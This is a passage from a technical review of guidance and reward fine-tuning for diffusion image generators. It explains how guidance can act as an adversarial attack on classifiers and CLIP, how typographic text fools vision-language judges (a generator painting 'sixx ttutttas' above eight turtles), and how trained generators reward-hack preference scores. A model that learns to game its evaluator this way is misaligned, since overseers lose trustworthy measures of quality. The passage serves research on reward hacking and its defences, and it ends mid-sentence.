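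When the generator received the category, raising the scale from 1 to 10 improved the Inception Score but worsened FID, which doubled, and sharply reduced recall. FID is best between those two scales, and choosing the scale by FID is itself a mild form of selection on a score.

### Why guidance resembles an attack

Someone who wants to fool a classifier also follows its gradient with respect to the pixels. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* showed how far invisible changes can move a score, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) explains how this can happen even in a linear model. Take a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values:

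score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Now add a tiny amount ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract it from every pixel with a negative one. Each change raises the score, so the total rise is

ε ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| )

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If these numbers run from 0 to 1 and a score is their weighted sum, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, then moving each number by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 5.9. A change of 1/255 is the smallest an ordinary image file can record. If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, an increase of 5.9 raises a 5% probability to 95%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.015.

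Real networks aren't linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports strongly non-linear behaviour even within a small distance of an image, and more in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The sum shows that tiny changes can be enough, but it doesn't fully explain why attacks on neural networks work.

Ordinary training does little to make a classifier's gradients meaningful. It rewards correct outputs on the training images, but those outputs don't determine how the classifier's output changes around each image. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss.

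Noise adds another problem. Most images during sampling look nothing like photographs, so a network trained only on clean pictures has to extrapolate. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their classifier on noisy images. They write that they could raise the gradient scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples.

### Guidance without a classifier

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) asked whether classifier guidance improves FID and the Inception Score simply because it acts as an adversarial attack on classifiers. Both scores depend on an ImageNet classifier, and the guidance comes from another classifier trained on the same categories. To find out, they built a form of guidance that uses no classifier.

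During training, they sometimes withheld the category, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each sampling step, the program makes both predictions and extrapolates from one past the other:

ε̃ = ε(x_t, y) + w ( ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t) )

Classifier-free guidance is based on Bayes' rule, by which p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) / p(x). If the conditional and unconditional predictions were exact, their difference would give the gradient of a classifier implied by the generator. Real networks' predictions are inexact, so their difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier.

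| w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

These results are for ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps. Classifier guidance had reached an FID of 2.97 at this size. The new method runs the network twice per step, so it is fairer to compare it at 128 steps, where its best FID is 3.02.

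The experiment shows that a sampler can improve FID and Inception Score about as much as classifier guidance does without using a classifier's gradient. It doesn't rule out that an attack contributed to the gains from classifier guidance, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. With strong guidance (w = 4), the Inception Score was the highest in the sweep, but FID worsened to about three times its value without guidance.

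### CLIP guidance and human judgement

A classifier knows only a fixed list of categories. To follow a written prompt, a program can use CLIP's encoders instead, f for images and g for texts. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, replace the classifier's gradient with that of the match between image and caption c:

shifted mean = μ + sΣ ∇( f(x_t) · g(c) )

They compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance, where the generator makes one prediction with the caption and one without. As they increased both guidance scales, classifier-free guidance gave nearly the best available trade-offs between FID and Inception Score and between precision and recall. CLIP guidance did better when they plotted CLIP similarity against FID, and it raised similarity much more.

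Human evaluators disagreed with CLIP's scores. They saw two images at a time and chose the more photorealistic one or the one that better matched the caption, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. The researchers first used human votes to find the best guidance scale for each method, then summarized the final comparisons as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Guidance | Elo, photorealism | Elo, match with caption |
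|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

A lead of d Elo points corresponds to winning a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. By this formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on photorealism and 62% on matching the caption, which is what CLIP similarity is meant to measure.

CLIP guidance did improve the samples, but by much less than CLIP similarity suggested. The scores for CLIP guidance imply a win rate over unguided sampling of 69% on captions, but only 52% on photorealism.

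Nichol and colleagues suspect that CLIP guidance finds adversarial examples for the CLIP model that scores the images. The guiding and scoring models were separate networks, so they would have to share weaknesses, which is plausible because their training data overlapped. The votes show that CLIP similarity ranked the methods wrongly, but they don't explain why. CLIP might also respond to visible features that people care less about.

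### Guides for unfinished images

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, describe two ways to deal with noisy intermediate images. Developers can train the guide on noisy images, which rules out scorers taken off the shelf. Or they can have the generator predict the finished picture at each step and score that:

x̂₀ = ( x_t − σ_t ε(x_t) ) / √α_t

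Here σ_t is the amount of noise in x_t and √α_t is the amount of image. Early in sampling, many pictures are still possible and the prediction is roughly their average, so the scorer receives a blurry image.

Training on noise also makes a guide harder to exploit. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, prove that if a loss never exceeds C, its average over added noise of size σ can change by at most about 0.8 C/σ per unit of change in the image. This limit grows without bound as the noise disappears towards the end of sampling, so the protection should be weakest while the fine detail forms.

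They also started from random backgrounds and followed two classifiers' gradients for 1,000 steps. The classifier trained on noisy images produced recognizable birds, while a standard ResNet-50 did not. In another test, they used a ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards an "indigo bird". The loss fell to a low level even in a run where guidance failed, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the failure.

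The evidence from GLIDE for noise-aware CLIP is weaker. Nichol and colleagues compared noise-aware CLIP with a popular program that used the public CLIP and several extra tricks, and judged the simpler noise-aware version equal or better. But they relied on sample images, and the two setups used different diffusion models. Training CLIP on noisy images is also not enough on its own, because the CLIP guide that lost to classifier-free guidance had been trained that way too.

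### Training the guide to resist attacks

Kawar and colleagues went further and attacked their classifier while training it. For each training image, they did the following:

1. Add the amount of noise that belongs to a randomly chosen sampling step.
2. Follow the classifier's gradient for up to seven small steps to make it misclassify the image, and stop as soon as it does.
3. Train the classifier to give the altered image its correct category.

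Earlier work had found that the gradients of such robust classifiers highlight features that people associate with a category. Kawar and colleagues used the gradients of their own robust classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's generator at 128 × 128 pixels.

| Guide | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-aware classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
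| Robust noise-aware classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

They then generated 200 pairs of images, one with each guide, using the same category and starting noise, and asked people which image was more realistic and closer to the description. An average of 25 people rated each pair. In 61.5% of pairs, most of the people who chose a side favoured the robust guide, and in 31.5% most favoured the ordinary one. Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust guide, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest saw no difference.

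The preference is real but moderate, and FID barely reflected it. A larger guidance scale also raises precision and lowers recall, so part of the preference may come from stronger guidance.

### Averaging over altered copies

A defence that takes less compute is to keep the scorer and change its input. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong et al., 2021) generated images by searching for the GAN input whose image had the highest CLIP similarity to a text. In one test, the search started from an image of a dog and used the text "A photo of a cat". The similarity rose, but the image remained a dog with slightly different colours. Limiting the search to the GAN's own output therefore did not prevent it from exploiting CLIP.

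The alternative, AugCLIP, averages the similarity over randomly altered copies of the image, with shifted colours, a new position or size, or a missing patch. To raise this average, a change has to work on most of the copies, which is much harder for a delicate pixel pattern. With AugCLIP as the target, the dog soon became a white cat, and ordinary CLIP similarity rose about as much as it had when it was optimized directly.

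Liu and colleagues also measured how often a network could pick an image's caption out of 100 candidates. They tested CLIP and an older retrieval network that their search did not use.

| Images for COCO captions | CLIP picks the right caption | Older network picks the right caption | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% | 6.09 |
| BigSleep | 91.9% | 28.8% | 66.46 |
| FuseDream | 96.4% | 65.6% | 21.16 |

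Images from BigSleep, an earlier program that also maximizes CLIP similarity, had higher CLIP similarity to their captions than real photographs did, but the held-out network recognized fewer than half as many of them as it did photographs. FuseDream's images did almost as well as photographs on that test.

We can't attribute all of that difference to averaging, because the table compares whole programs, and FuseDream also tries 10,000 starting points and blends the best ones. Shen and colleagues apply the same remedy to diffusion models by averaging the guide's gradient over altered copies of the predicted clean image. They prefer these alterations to plain noise because a good average over noise would require an impractical number of copies.

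### Saturated colours without an outside network

Ho and Salimans noticed that strong classifier-free guidance produces saturated colours. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, trace this to the extrapolation itself. Let D be the clean image that the generator predicts with the prompt, and Δ the difference between D and its prediction without the prompt. The guided prediction is

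D + (w − 1)Δ

Their w is Ho and Salimans' w plus 1, so w = 1 means no guidance. They split Δ into a part parallel to D, which is a multiple of the image itself, and a part at right angles to it. If the parallel part Δ∥ points the same way as D, adding it gives

D + (w − 1)Δ∥ = [ 1 + (w − 1) ‖Δ∥‖ / ‖D‖ ] D

This works like a contrast control. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the parallel part is 5% as long as D. With w = 4, guidance multiplies every value by 1.15, so 0.6 becomes 0.69. With w = 15, the factor is 1.7, and 0.6 becomes 1.02, which is outside the range. This can happen again at the next step.

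In sample images, applying only the parallel part raised saturation and barely changed quality, while applying only the other part improved quality without oversaturating the images. The researchers' method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks the parallel part, limits the size of each update and subtracts some of the previous updates. The table compares APG with ordinary classifier-free guidance (CFG), with saturation averaged over all pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

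| Model | w | FID: CFG | FID: APG | Recall: CFG | Recall: APG | Saturation: CFG | Saturation: APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.42 | 6.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.14 | 9.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.29 | 25.35 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, saturation fell by more than a third while FID barely changed, so FID was a poor detector of this fault.

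Later work supports this explanation. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) adds the projection to another guidance method and reports more realistic colours. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) examines autoguidance, which extrapolates from a weaker generator to a stronger one. The parallel part was 50% to 60% as long as the whole difference, and pictures became oversaturated above a scale of about 2. The projection raised this limit to between 2.5 and 3. Garish colours alone therefore do not prove that a generator has exploited a scorer.

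### Preference models as guides

Recent systems often steer towards a preference model's score r(x). In theory, guidance should sample images in proportion to p(x) · exp(r(x)). At a noisy step, this requires averaging exp(r) over the clean images that the noisy image could become. Implementations usually replace this average with the score of one or a few predicted images.

The shortcut of scoring only the mean prediction can pull too hard. Suppose the reward depends only on brightness b and equals −2(b − b*)², where b* is the ideal, and that at some sampling step the brightness of the finished picture has mean m and variance v. The exact average pulls m towards b* with strength 4(b* − m)/(1 + 4v), while the shortcut pulls with strength 4(b* − m). The shortcut's pull is five times too strong when v = 1, as might happen early in sampling, but only 4% too strong when v = 0.01, near the end.

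*Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves that, for Gaussian distributions, estimating the average from a limited number of samples causes significant reward hacking within a mode (among pictures of one general kind). The sampler can therefore cause some overshooting even when the reward has no flaws. To counter this, the paper reduces the reward's weight on a schedule during sampling, a method it also tests on the text-to-image model FLUX.1.

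Other methods leave the sampling steps alone and optimize the random noise that the generator starts from. Clark and colleagues point out that this is slow because the program must repeat the search for every prompt and every score. Noise optimization also has failures similar to FuseDream's dog, which came from a generator too, even though the generator still produces every image in its normal way. In *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), a method called DNO raised PickScore over 30 optimization steps while adding unnatural fine-grained patterns to textured areas.

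*MIRA* (2025) reports high-contrast, oversaturated images from the same kind of search. It shows that the common precaution of keeping the optimized noise close to the original isn't enough, because a tiny change to the starting noise can produce a very different picture. Its method instead penalizes changes in the distribution of generated images.

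## Shortcuts in text-image alignment scores

An image can get a high CLIP similarity score without showing what the prompt describes, even if it contains no hidden pixel pattern. CLIP's scores depend little on word order and track numbers poorly, and a word painted into a picture can raise the score as much as the object it names. When an image exploits any of these weaknesses, people can easily see that it doesn't match the prompt.

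### Swapped words and wrong numbers

"The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words. Suppose a text encoder simply added up one vector v for each word:

g(caption) = v(the) + v(horse) + v(is) + v(eating) + v(the) + v(grass)

The order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so both captions would get the same vector, and every image would match both equally well. Researchers call such an encoder a bag of words. CLIP's text encoder receives the words in order, but that order has little effect on CLIP's scores.

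*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could tell an image's correct caption from one with words swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" from "the open cat and the crouched door". Across more than 50,000 cases, CLIP picked the correct caption 62% of the time for attributes, 61% for verbs and 56% for spatial relations, compared with 50% for guessing. BLIP, the network behind ImageReward, reached 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs.

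Researchers attribute CLIP's insensitivity to word order to its training, which rewards it for matching each image with its own caption among many others. The other captions usually describe different things, so the nouns alone are often enough to identify the right one. When the researchers shuffled the words of the captions in two standard matching tests, most models did almost as well as before. A generator trained on CLIP similarity would therefore gain little by putting the right colour on the right object.

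*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports results on Winoground, a test in which each item has two images and two captions. A scorer must choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Guessing gets all four choices right in 16.7% of items, people in 85.5%, and CLIP in only 7.8%. CLIP chose the right image for both captions in 11.5% of items, compared with 25% for guessing, so it must often have chosen the same image for both. PickScore and HPSv2, which were further trained on human preferences, got all four choices right in only 6.8% and 4.0% of items.

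CLIP also got 7.8% on counting items. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) tested several versions of CLIP on purpose-built images and texts and concluded that the models do not understand quantity well. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) tries to correct this by further training CLIP on captions that state the number of objects. For each image, it adds a copy of the caption with a wrong number and trains CLIP to distinguish the two captions.

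### Painted words

*Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) describes a typographic attack in which CLIP classified a photograph of a Granny Smith apple as a bee after "bee" was written across it. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes this weakness to CLIP's reliance on text during training. *Less is More* (2023) tries to reduce that reliance by removing or blurring the writing in CLIP's training images. To test the result, it prints on every ImageNet test picture the name of the category that CLIP most easily confuses with the right one.

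In those tests a person adds the word, but an optimizer can add it too. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) shows pictures from VQGAN+CLIP, a program that searches for an image with high CLIP similarity to a prompt. For "peas", "corn" and "flower", the pictures contained the words themselves. The paper's defense adds a learned token to the text to weaken the link between a word's meaning and its written form. With the token added, the program drew nonsense strings instead. These are sample images, so we can't tell from them how often either result occurs.

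### Eight turtles and "sixx ttutttas"

The best-known case involves a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method called DDPO. They wanted to reward pictures for matching their prompts without paying people to rate them, so they automated the judgement:

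1. The generator makes pictures for a prompt.
2. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers the question "what is happening in this image?" for each one.
3. BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, compares the answer with the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning makes pictures with above-average rewards for that prompt more likely.

The reward is the recall part of BERTScore, which turns every word of both texts into a vector:

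reward = (1/n) Σ_i max_j cos(p_i, d_j)

Here p_1 to p_n are the vectors for the words in the prompt, and the d_j are those for the words in LLaVA's description. Each word in the prompt gets credit for its closest match in the description. If the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA describes "eight turtles", "turtles" gets full credit and "six" still gets some, because number words tend to have similar vectors. A wrong count therefore lowers the reward only slightly. But small differences still affect training, because DDPO divides by the spread of rewards for each prompt.

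At first, the method made pictures match their prompts better. Black and colleagues trained the generator to draw 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The base model had never succeeded at some of these scenes, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", and the trained model drew them much more faithfully. It also improved on activities it had not trained on, such as taking an exam. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not mention style. The researchers suggest this happened because most existing pictures of such scenes are cartoons, or because LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily, in which case the generator was already adapting to the model that scored it.

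When prompts asked for a number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. In one example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. BERTScore receives only LLaVA's description, so it can't correct the mistake once LLaVA reports six turtles.

DDPO doesn't use LLaVA's gradient, so the generator must have learned this shortcut by trial and error. The spelling only had to be good enough for LLaVA, so presumably some early pictures received slightly higher rewards because they contained marks that looked a little like a number word, and training made such marks more common.

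Black and colleagues describe the case in an appendix and do not report how often it happened. They used no KL penalty, and for their other examples they hand-picked the last version of each model before its pictures deteriorated. But other vision-language models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

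### When CLIP grades its own work

The same experiment often uses CLIP in several places. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 use a CLIP text encoder to process the prompt, a sampler may follow CLIP's gradient, and CLIP similarity, the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all score the result with CLIP features. If CLIP gives nearly the same vector to "a black dog and a brown cat" and "a brown dog and a black cat", a generator that relies on that vector may swap the colors, and a metric that relies on it won't detect the error.

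Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect this is why generators with CLIP text encoders often get relations wrong. They point out that Imagen, which uses the language model T5 instead, did better on such prompts. Imagen differs from those generators in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A grader from another family can reveal a large gap, as the older retrieval network did when it failed to match most of BigSleep's images to their captions, but a related grader may miss it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without a KL penalty. The outputs converged on a single style, yet the aesthetic predictor's score rose from 5.39 to 6.15. They suggest that overlap with PickScore kept the quality measures from falling.

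Vision-language judges raise the same problem. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained generators with feedback from one Qwen3-VL model and evaluated them with a smaller one. To rule out bias shared within the Qwen family, they added a judge from another family, InternVL3.5, and a score based on an object detector, and their main findings held.

### Counting with an object detector

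*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a detector-based score that uses explicit checks instead of CLIP for most of the scoring. An object detector finds each object and draws a box around it. The program then counts the boxes and compares their coordinates to decide whether one object is above or to the left of another. To check colour, it cuts out each object, makes the background grey and uses CLIP to choose the colour that fits best.

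GenEval largely removes the problem of swapped words, because it takes position from coordinates and gives CLIP only one object at a time. It should also stop painted words from being counted as animals, since the detector has to find the animals themselves. On counting, GenEval agreed with people 22 percentage points more often than CLIP similarity did. Over all tasks, it agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 80% for CLIP similarity and 88% between two human annotators.

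GenEval has become less accurate as generators have improved. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators. GenEval's score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 44.8%, close to the human score of 42.5%, but its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 75.4%, well below the human score of 93.1%. GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO photographs, where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and it can miss a table that looks different. A generator trained on GenEval could therefore raise its score by drawing tables like those in COCO, even if people already accepted the tables it drew before.

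*EPIC* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between two automatic graders. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had rejected. The audit covered only rejected images from the paper's own method, so it doesn't measure how often GenEval is too lenient.

### Asking questions about the picture

Other scores use a vision-language model to answer questions. *TIFA* (2023) generates several multiple-choice questions from the prompt and reports the share that the model answers correctly from the image. VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, uses a single question:

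VQAScore = P( "Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no." )

VQAScore's model processes the whole sentence together with the image, so word order can affect the answer. With the researchers' own model, VQAScore got all four choices right in 46.0% of Winoground items and 54.9% of those that involve counting. TIFA with the same model got 16.0% overall, about the same as guessing. Splitting a prompt into questions, as TIFA does, can make the score ignore word order again. If a prompt describes one angry person and one happy one, the question "is someone angry?" has the same answer when their moods are swapped.

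VQAScore probably doesn't remove the painted-word shortcut, because the model in Lin and colleagues' best version gets its image features from CLIP. *DEPICT* (2026) describes a newer score that measures how well a model's answers agree when it answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt. The instructions for the image restrict the model to visual evidence, which includes any writing in the picture.

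VQAScore works well as a target for mild selection. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) reports that choosing the best of three to nine images by VQAScore raised human ratings two to three times as much as choosing by PickScore or ImageReward.

Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore also goes out of date. They ran it with three successive versions of Qwen-VL, and each agreed with people less on generators released after it. Their alternative, Soft-TIFA, writes one question for each fact in the prompt and combines the probabilities of the right answers:

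score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Soft-TIFA's agreement with people fell less on newer generators. Given a random correct image and a random incorrect one, Soft-TIFA scored the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. But Soft-TIFA gives partial credit, so an image with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.43, although a person would call it wrong. Gemini averaged 44.6% on Soft-TIFA, while people accepted 31.0% of its images.

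### Training on the new scores

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's checks. For counting prompts, the reward is

r = 1 − |number detected − number requested| / number requested

With this reward, an image with eight turtles instead of six would earn 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, whatever text appears above them. GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, however, scores on a separate set of prompts fell. DeQA, which rates image quality, dropped from 4.07 to 2.77, and ImageReward dropped from 0.87 to 0.44. The penalty prevented almost all of this decline.

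The improvement in counting and placement is probably real. In separate generalization tests, training on 60 kinds of object raised accuracy on 20 other kinds from 64% to 90%, and training on prompts for two to four objects raised accuracy on prompts for five or six from 13% to 48%. The same detector scored these tests, so some of the gain could come from objects that are easier to detect. But for the closely related Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, GenEval's score was only about 7 points below the score from human raters, a gap too small to explain a 32-point rise.

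Hong and colleagues trained another generator, Janus-Pro, on a detector and found no consistent rise in VQAScore. Their tests on pairs of images, one intact and one visibly defective, help explain why quality can fall during such training. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of 202 pairs, and a vision-language model trained to judge prompt alignment did so in 149. These rewards don't penalize a generator for drawing a bent tennis racket, as long as the racket is still recognizable.

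Question-answering scores also don't measure anything the prompt leaves out. Li and colleagues tested a method in which a vision-language model examines a failed picture and rewrites the prompt in more detail. The generator then learns to produce from the original prompt what it would have produced from the rewritten one. When "four brown monkeys" yielded only three, the rewrite corrected the count but also added a mossy log and a golden sunset.

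To measure the effect, the researchers told the model to include warm sunset light in every rewrite. Within five rounds of training, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures with a sunset rose from 2.2% to over 80%, while Soft-TIFA scores barely rose or fell. This isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because the generator was imitating rewrites, not maximizing a score. But Soft-TIFA couldn't have detected the change, because it checks only facts in the prompt.

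The remedy uses two versions of each rewrite that differ only in the mistake, such as "four monkeys" and "three monkeys", and trains on the difference between the generator's predictions for them. The sunset appears in both versions, so it mostly cancels out. Fewer than 4% of the pictures then contained a sunset, and with the ordinary rewrites Soft-TIFA rose by 11.1 points.

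## How generators are trained on aesthetic and preference scores

Developers train generators to score higher on aesthetic predictors and preference models either by backpropagating the scorer's gradient into the generator or by policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which uses only the score. Several papers argue that backpropagation leads to reward hacking sooner, but few experiments compare the two methods fairly.

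### Backpropagation through the score

Clark and colleagues call their version DRaFT. It maximizes

J(θ) = average over prompts c and starting noise x_T of r( sample(θ, c, x_T), c )

θ stands for the generator's parameters, "sample" is the whole denoising process, and r is the score of the finished picture. Backpropagation computes how each parameter affects the score by working backwards through the scorer, the decoder that produces the pixels, and the denoising steps, in turn. To save memory, DRaFT freezes the original network and trains a small add-on called LoRA, which adds a product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix.

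Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps worked worse than backpropagating through only the last few. DRaFT-K differentiates only the last K steps and treats the earlier ones as fixed. This saves computation and makes each update more effective, because the gradient tends to explode as K grows. If each step increased the gradient by 20%, for example, 10 steps would multiply it by about 6 and 50 steps by about 9,100. On the aesthetic score, results got worse once K exceeded 10, and K = 1 gave the highest reward for a given amount of computation.

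A gradient from the last step still changes the whole process, because the model uses the same parameters at every step. Clark and colleagues switched the add-on off for either the early or the late steps and found that it affected the pictures in both. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds new noise to the finished picture twice, removes it in one step each time and sums the gradients. It learns about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computation.

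ReFL, an earlier method published with ImageReward, doesn't finish the picture. It stops at a random step near the end of sampling, predicts the clean picture x̂₀ in one jump and scores that. In the notation of *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), its objective is roughly

J = J_pre + λ · average of φ( r(x̂₀, c) )

J_pre is the diffusion model's ordinary training objective on real pictures, φ rescales the reward, and λ sets its weight.

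Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score, which runs from 1 to 10, more than 200 times faster than DDPO, the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues. Both methods trained on the names of 45 animals, and DDPO needed 50,000 scored pictures to reach 7.4. DRaFT's advantage over policy-gradient methods can be much smaller in other settings. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts. ReFL took 6.9 hours to converge, DRaFT 8.4 and their own policy-gradient method 12.1.

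Backpropagation also needs a differentiable score, which rules out rewards such as a count of detected objects. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that developers would have to train a differentiable substitute, even if they already had an accurate score. The substitute would be another proxy that the generator could exploit.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

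DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision. The generator receives the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture x_t, and draws the next picture x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ and a fixed variance σ_t². Only the finished picture x₀ earns a reward. The gradient is

∇J = average of r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

For a Gaussian, log p_θ is −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²) plus a constant, so raising it moves the predicted mean μ_θ towards the sampled picture x_{t−1}. Suppose the random noise at one step makes a dog's coat slightly brighter. Training then shifts the network's prediction towards a brighter coat if the finished picture scores above average, and away from one if it scores below average. It does this without any information from the scorer about which pixels helped.

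Each denoising step receives the final image's score as its reward, whether or not that step contributed to the score, so the gradient estimates are noisy. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes methods like DDPO as unstable, especially at large scale.

To get more out of each batch, DDPO updates the generator several times on the same pictures. It corrects for the difference between the current generator and the one that made them with the ratio ρ = p_θ / p_old, and maximizes

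min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

A is the advantage, or how far the reward is above or below a baseline. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ further than ε from 1. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.0001. But Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) point out in *ReDiF* that clipping limits each update but not the total change over many updates.

The baseline has to account for some prompts being easier than others. DDPO keeps a running average of the reward for each prompt, which is impractical with 1.5 million prompts. Zhang and colleagues instead compare each picture's reward with those of the whole batch, so a mediocre picture can get a positive advantage just because its prompt was easy.

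### Comparing pictures in a group

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO avoid this by generating several pictures for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026) describes both as combining DDPO's formulation with GRPO, a method developed for language models. For a group of G pictures with rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage of picture i is

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

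where std is the standard deviation. As *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, A_i is the same for every denoising step.

The models that Flow-GRPO trains, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, normally add no noise during sampling, so the starting noise fully determines the picture. Policy-gradient training needs random variation, so both methods replace the deterministic sampler with a random one that should produce the same overall distribution of pictures. Liu and colleagues found that reducing the randomness made training much less efficient.

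Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it also magnifies trivial differences. The table gives the advantages for two groups of four pictures.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, group with a near tie | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.702 | 0.705 |
| Scores, group with clear differences | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Advantage, both groups | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |

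In the near tie, the mean score is 0.702 and the standard deviation is 0.00187, so picture 4's advantage is 0.003 / 0.00187 = 1.60. In the other group, the differences and the standard deviation are both 100 times larger, so the advantages are the same. Training pushes equally hard in both cases, even though, if these were Bradley–Terry scores, people would prefer picture 4 to picture 1 about 50.1% of the time in the near tie and 62% of the time in the other group. When four pictures are equally good, training reinforces whatever made the scorer rate one of them 0.003 above average, such as slightly stronger colours.

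*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and links it to reward hacking. Its remedy uses a model that compares two pictures at a time. Each picture's win rate w_i within the group replaces its score:

A_i = ( w_i − mean(w₁, …, w_G) ) / std(w₁, …, w_G)

According to the paper, win rates spread more widely than raw scores and are less sensitive to small errors in the reward model.

A wider spread doesn't by itself solve the problem. If the comparison model always preferred the higher-scoring picture in the near tie, the win rates would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Differences that hardly matter would still produce a strong training signal. Pairwise comparison therefore protects against this only if the comparison model judges close pairs better than separate scoring does.

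### Does seeing the gradient make hacking worse?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the scorer's gradient. Hong and colleagues repeat this as a hypothesis, while *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) states it as a drawback of such methods. Tighkhorshid and colleagues explain that backpropagation follows the scorer's gradient exactly for every picture, including in directions that raise the score without improving the picture, whereas a policy gradient follows it only on average, after random noise has smoothed it.

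A one-dimensional example shows how the smoothing works. Let a picture be a single number x, and let its score be

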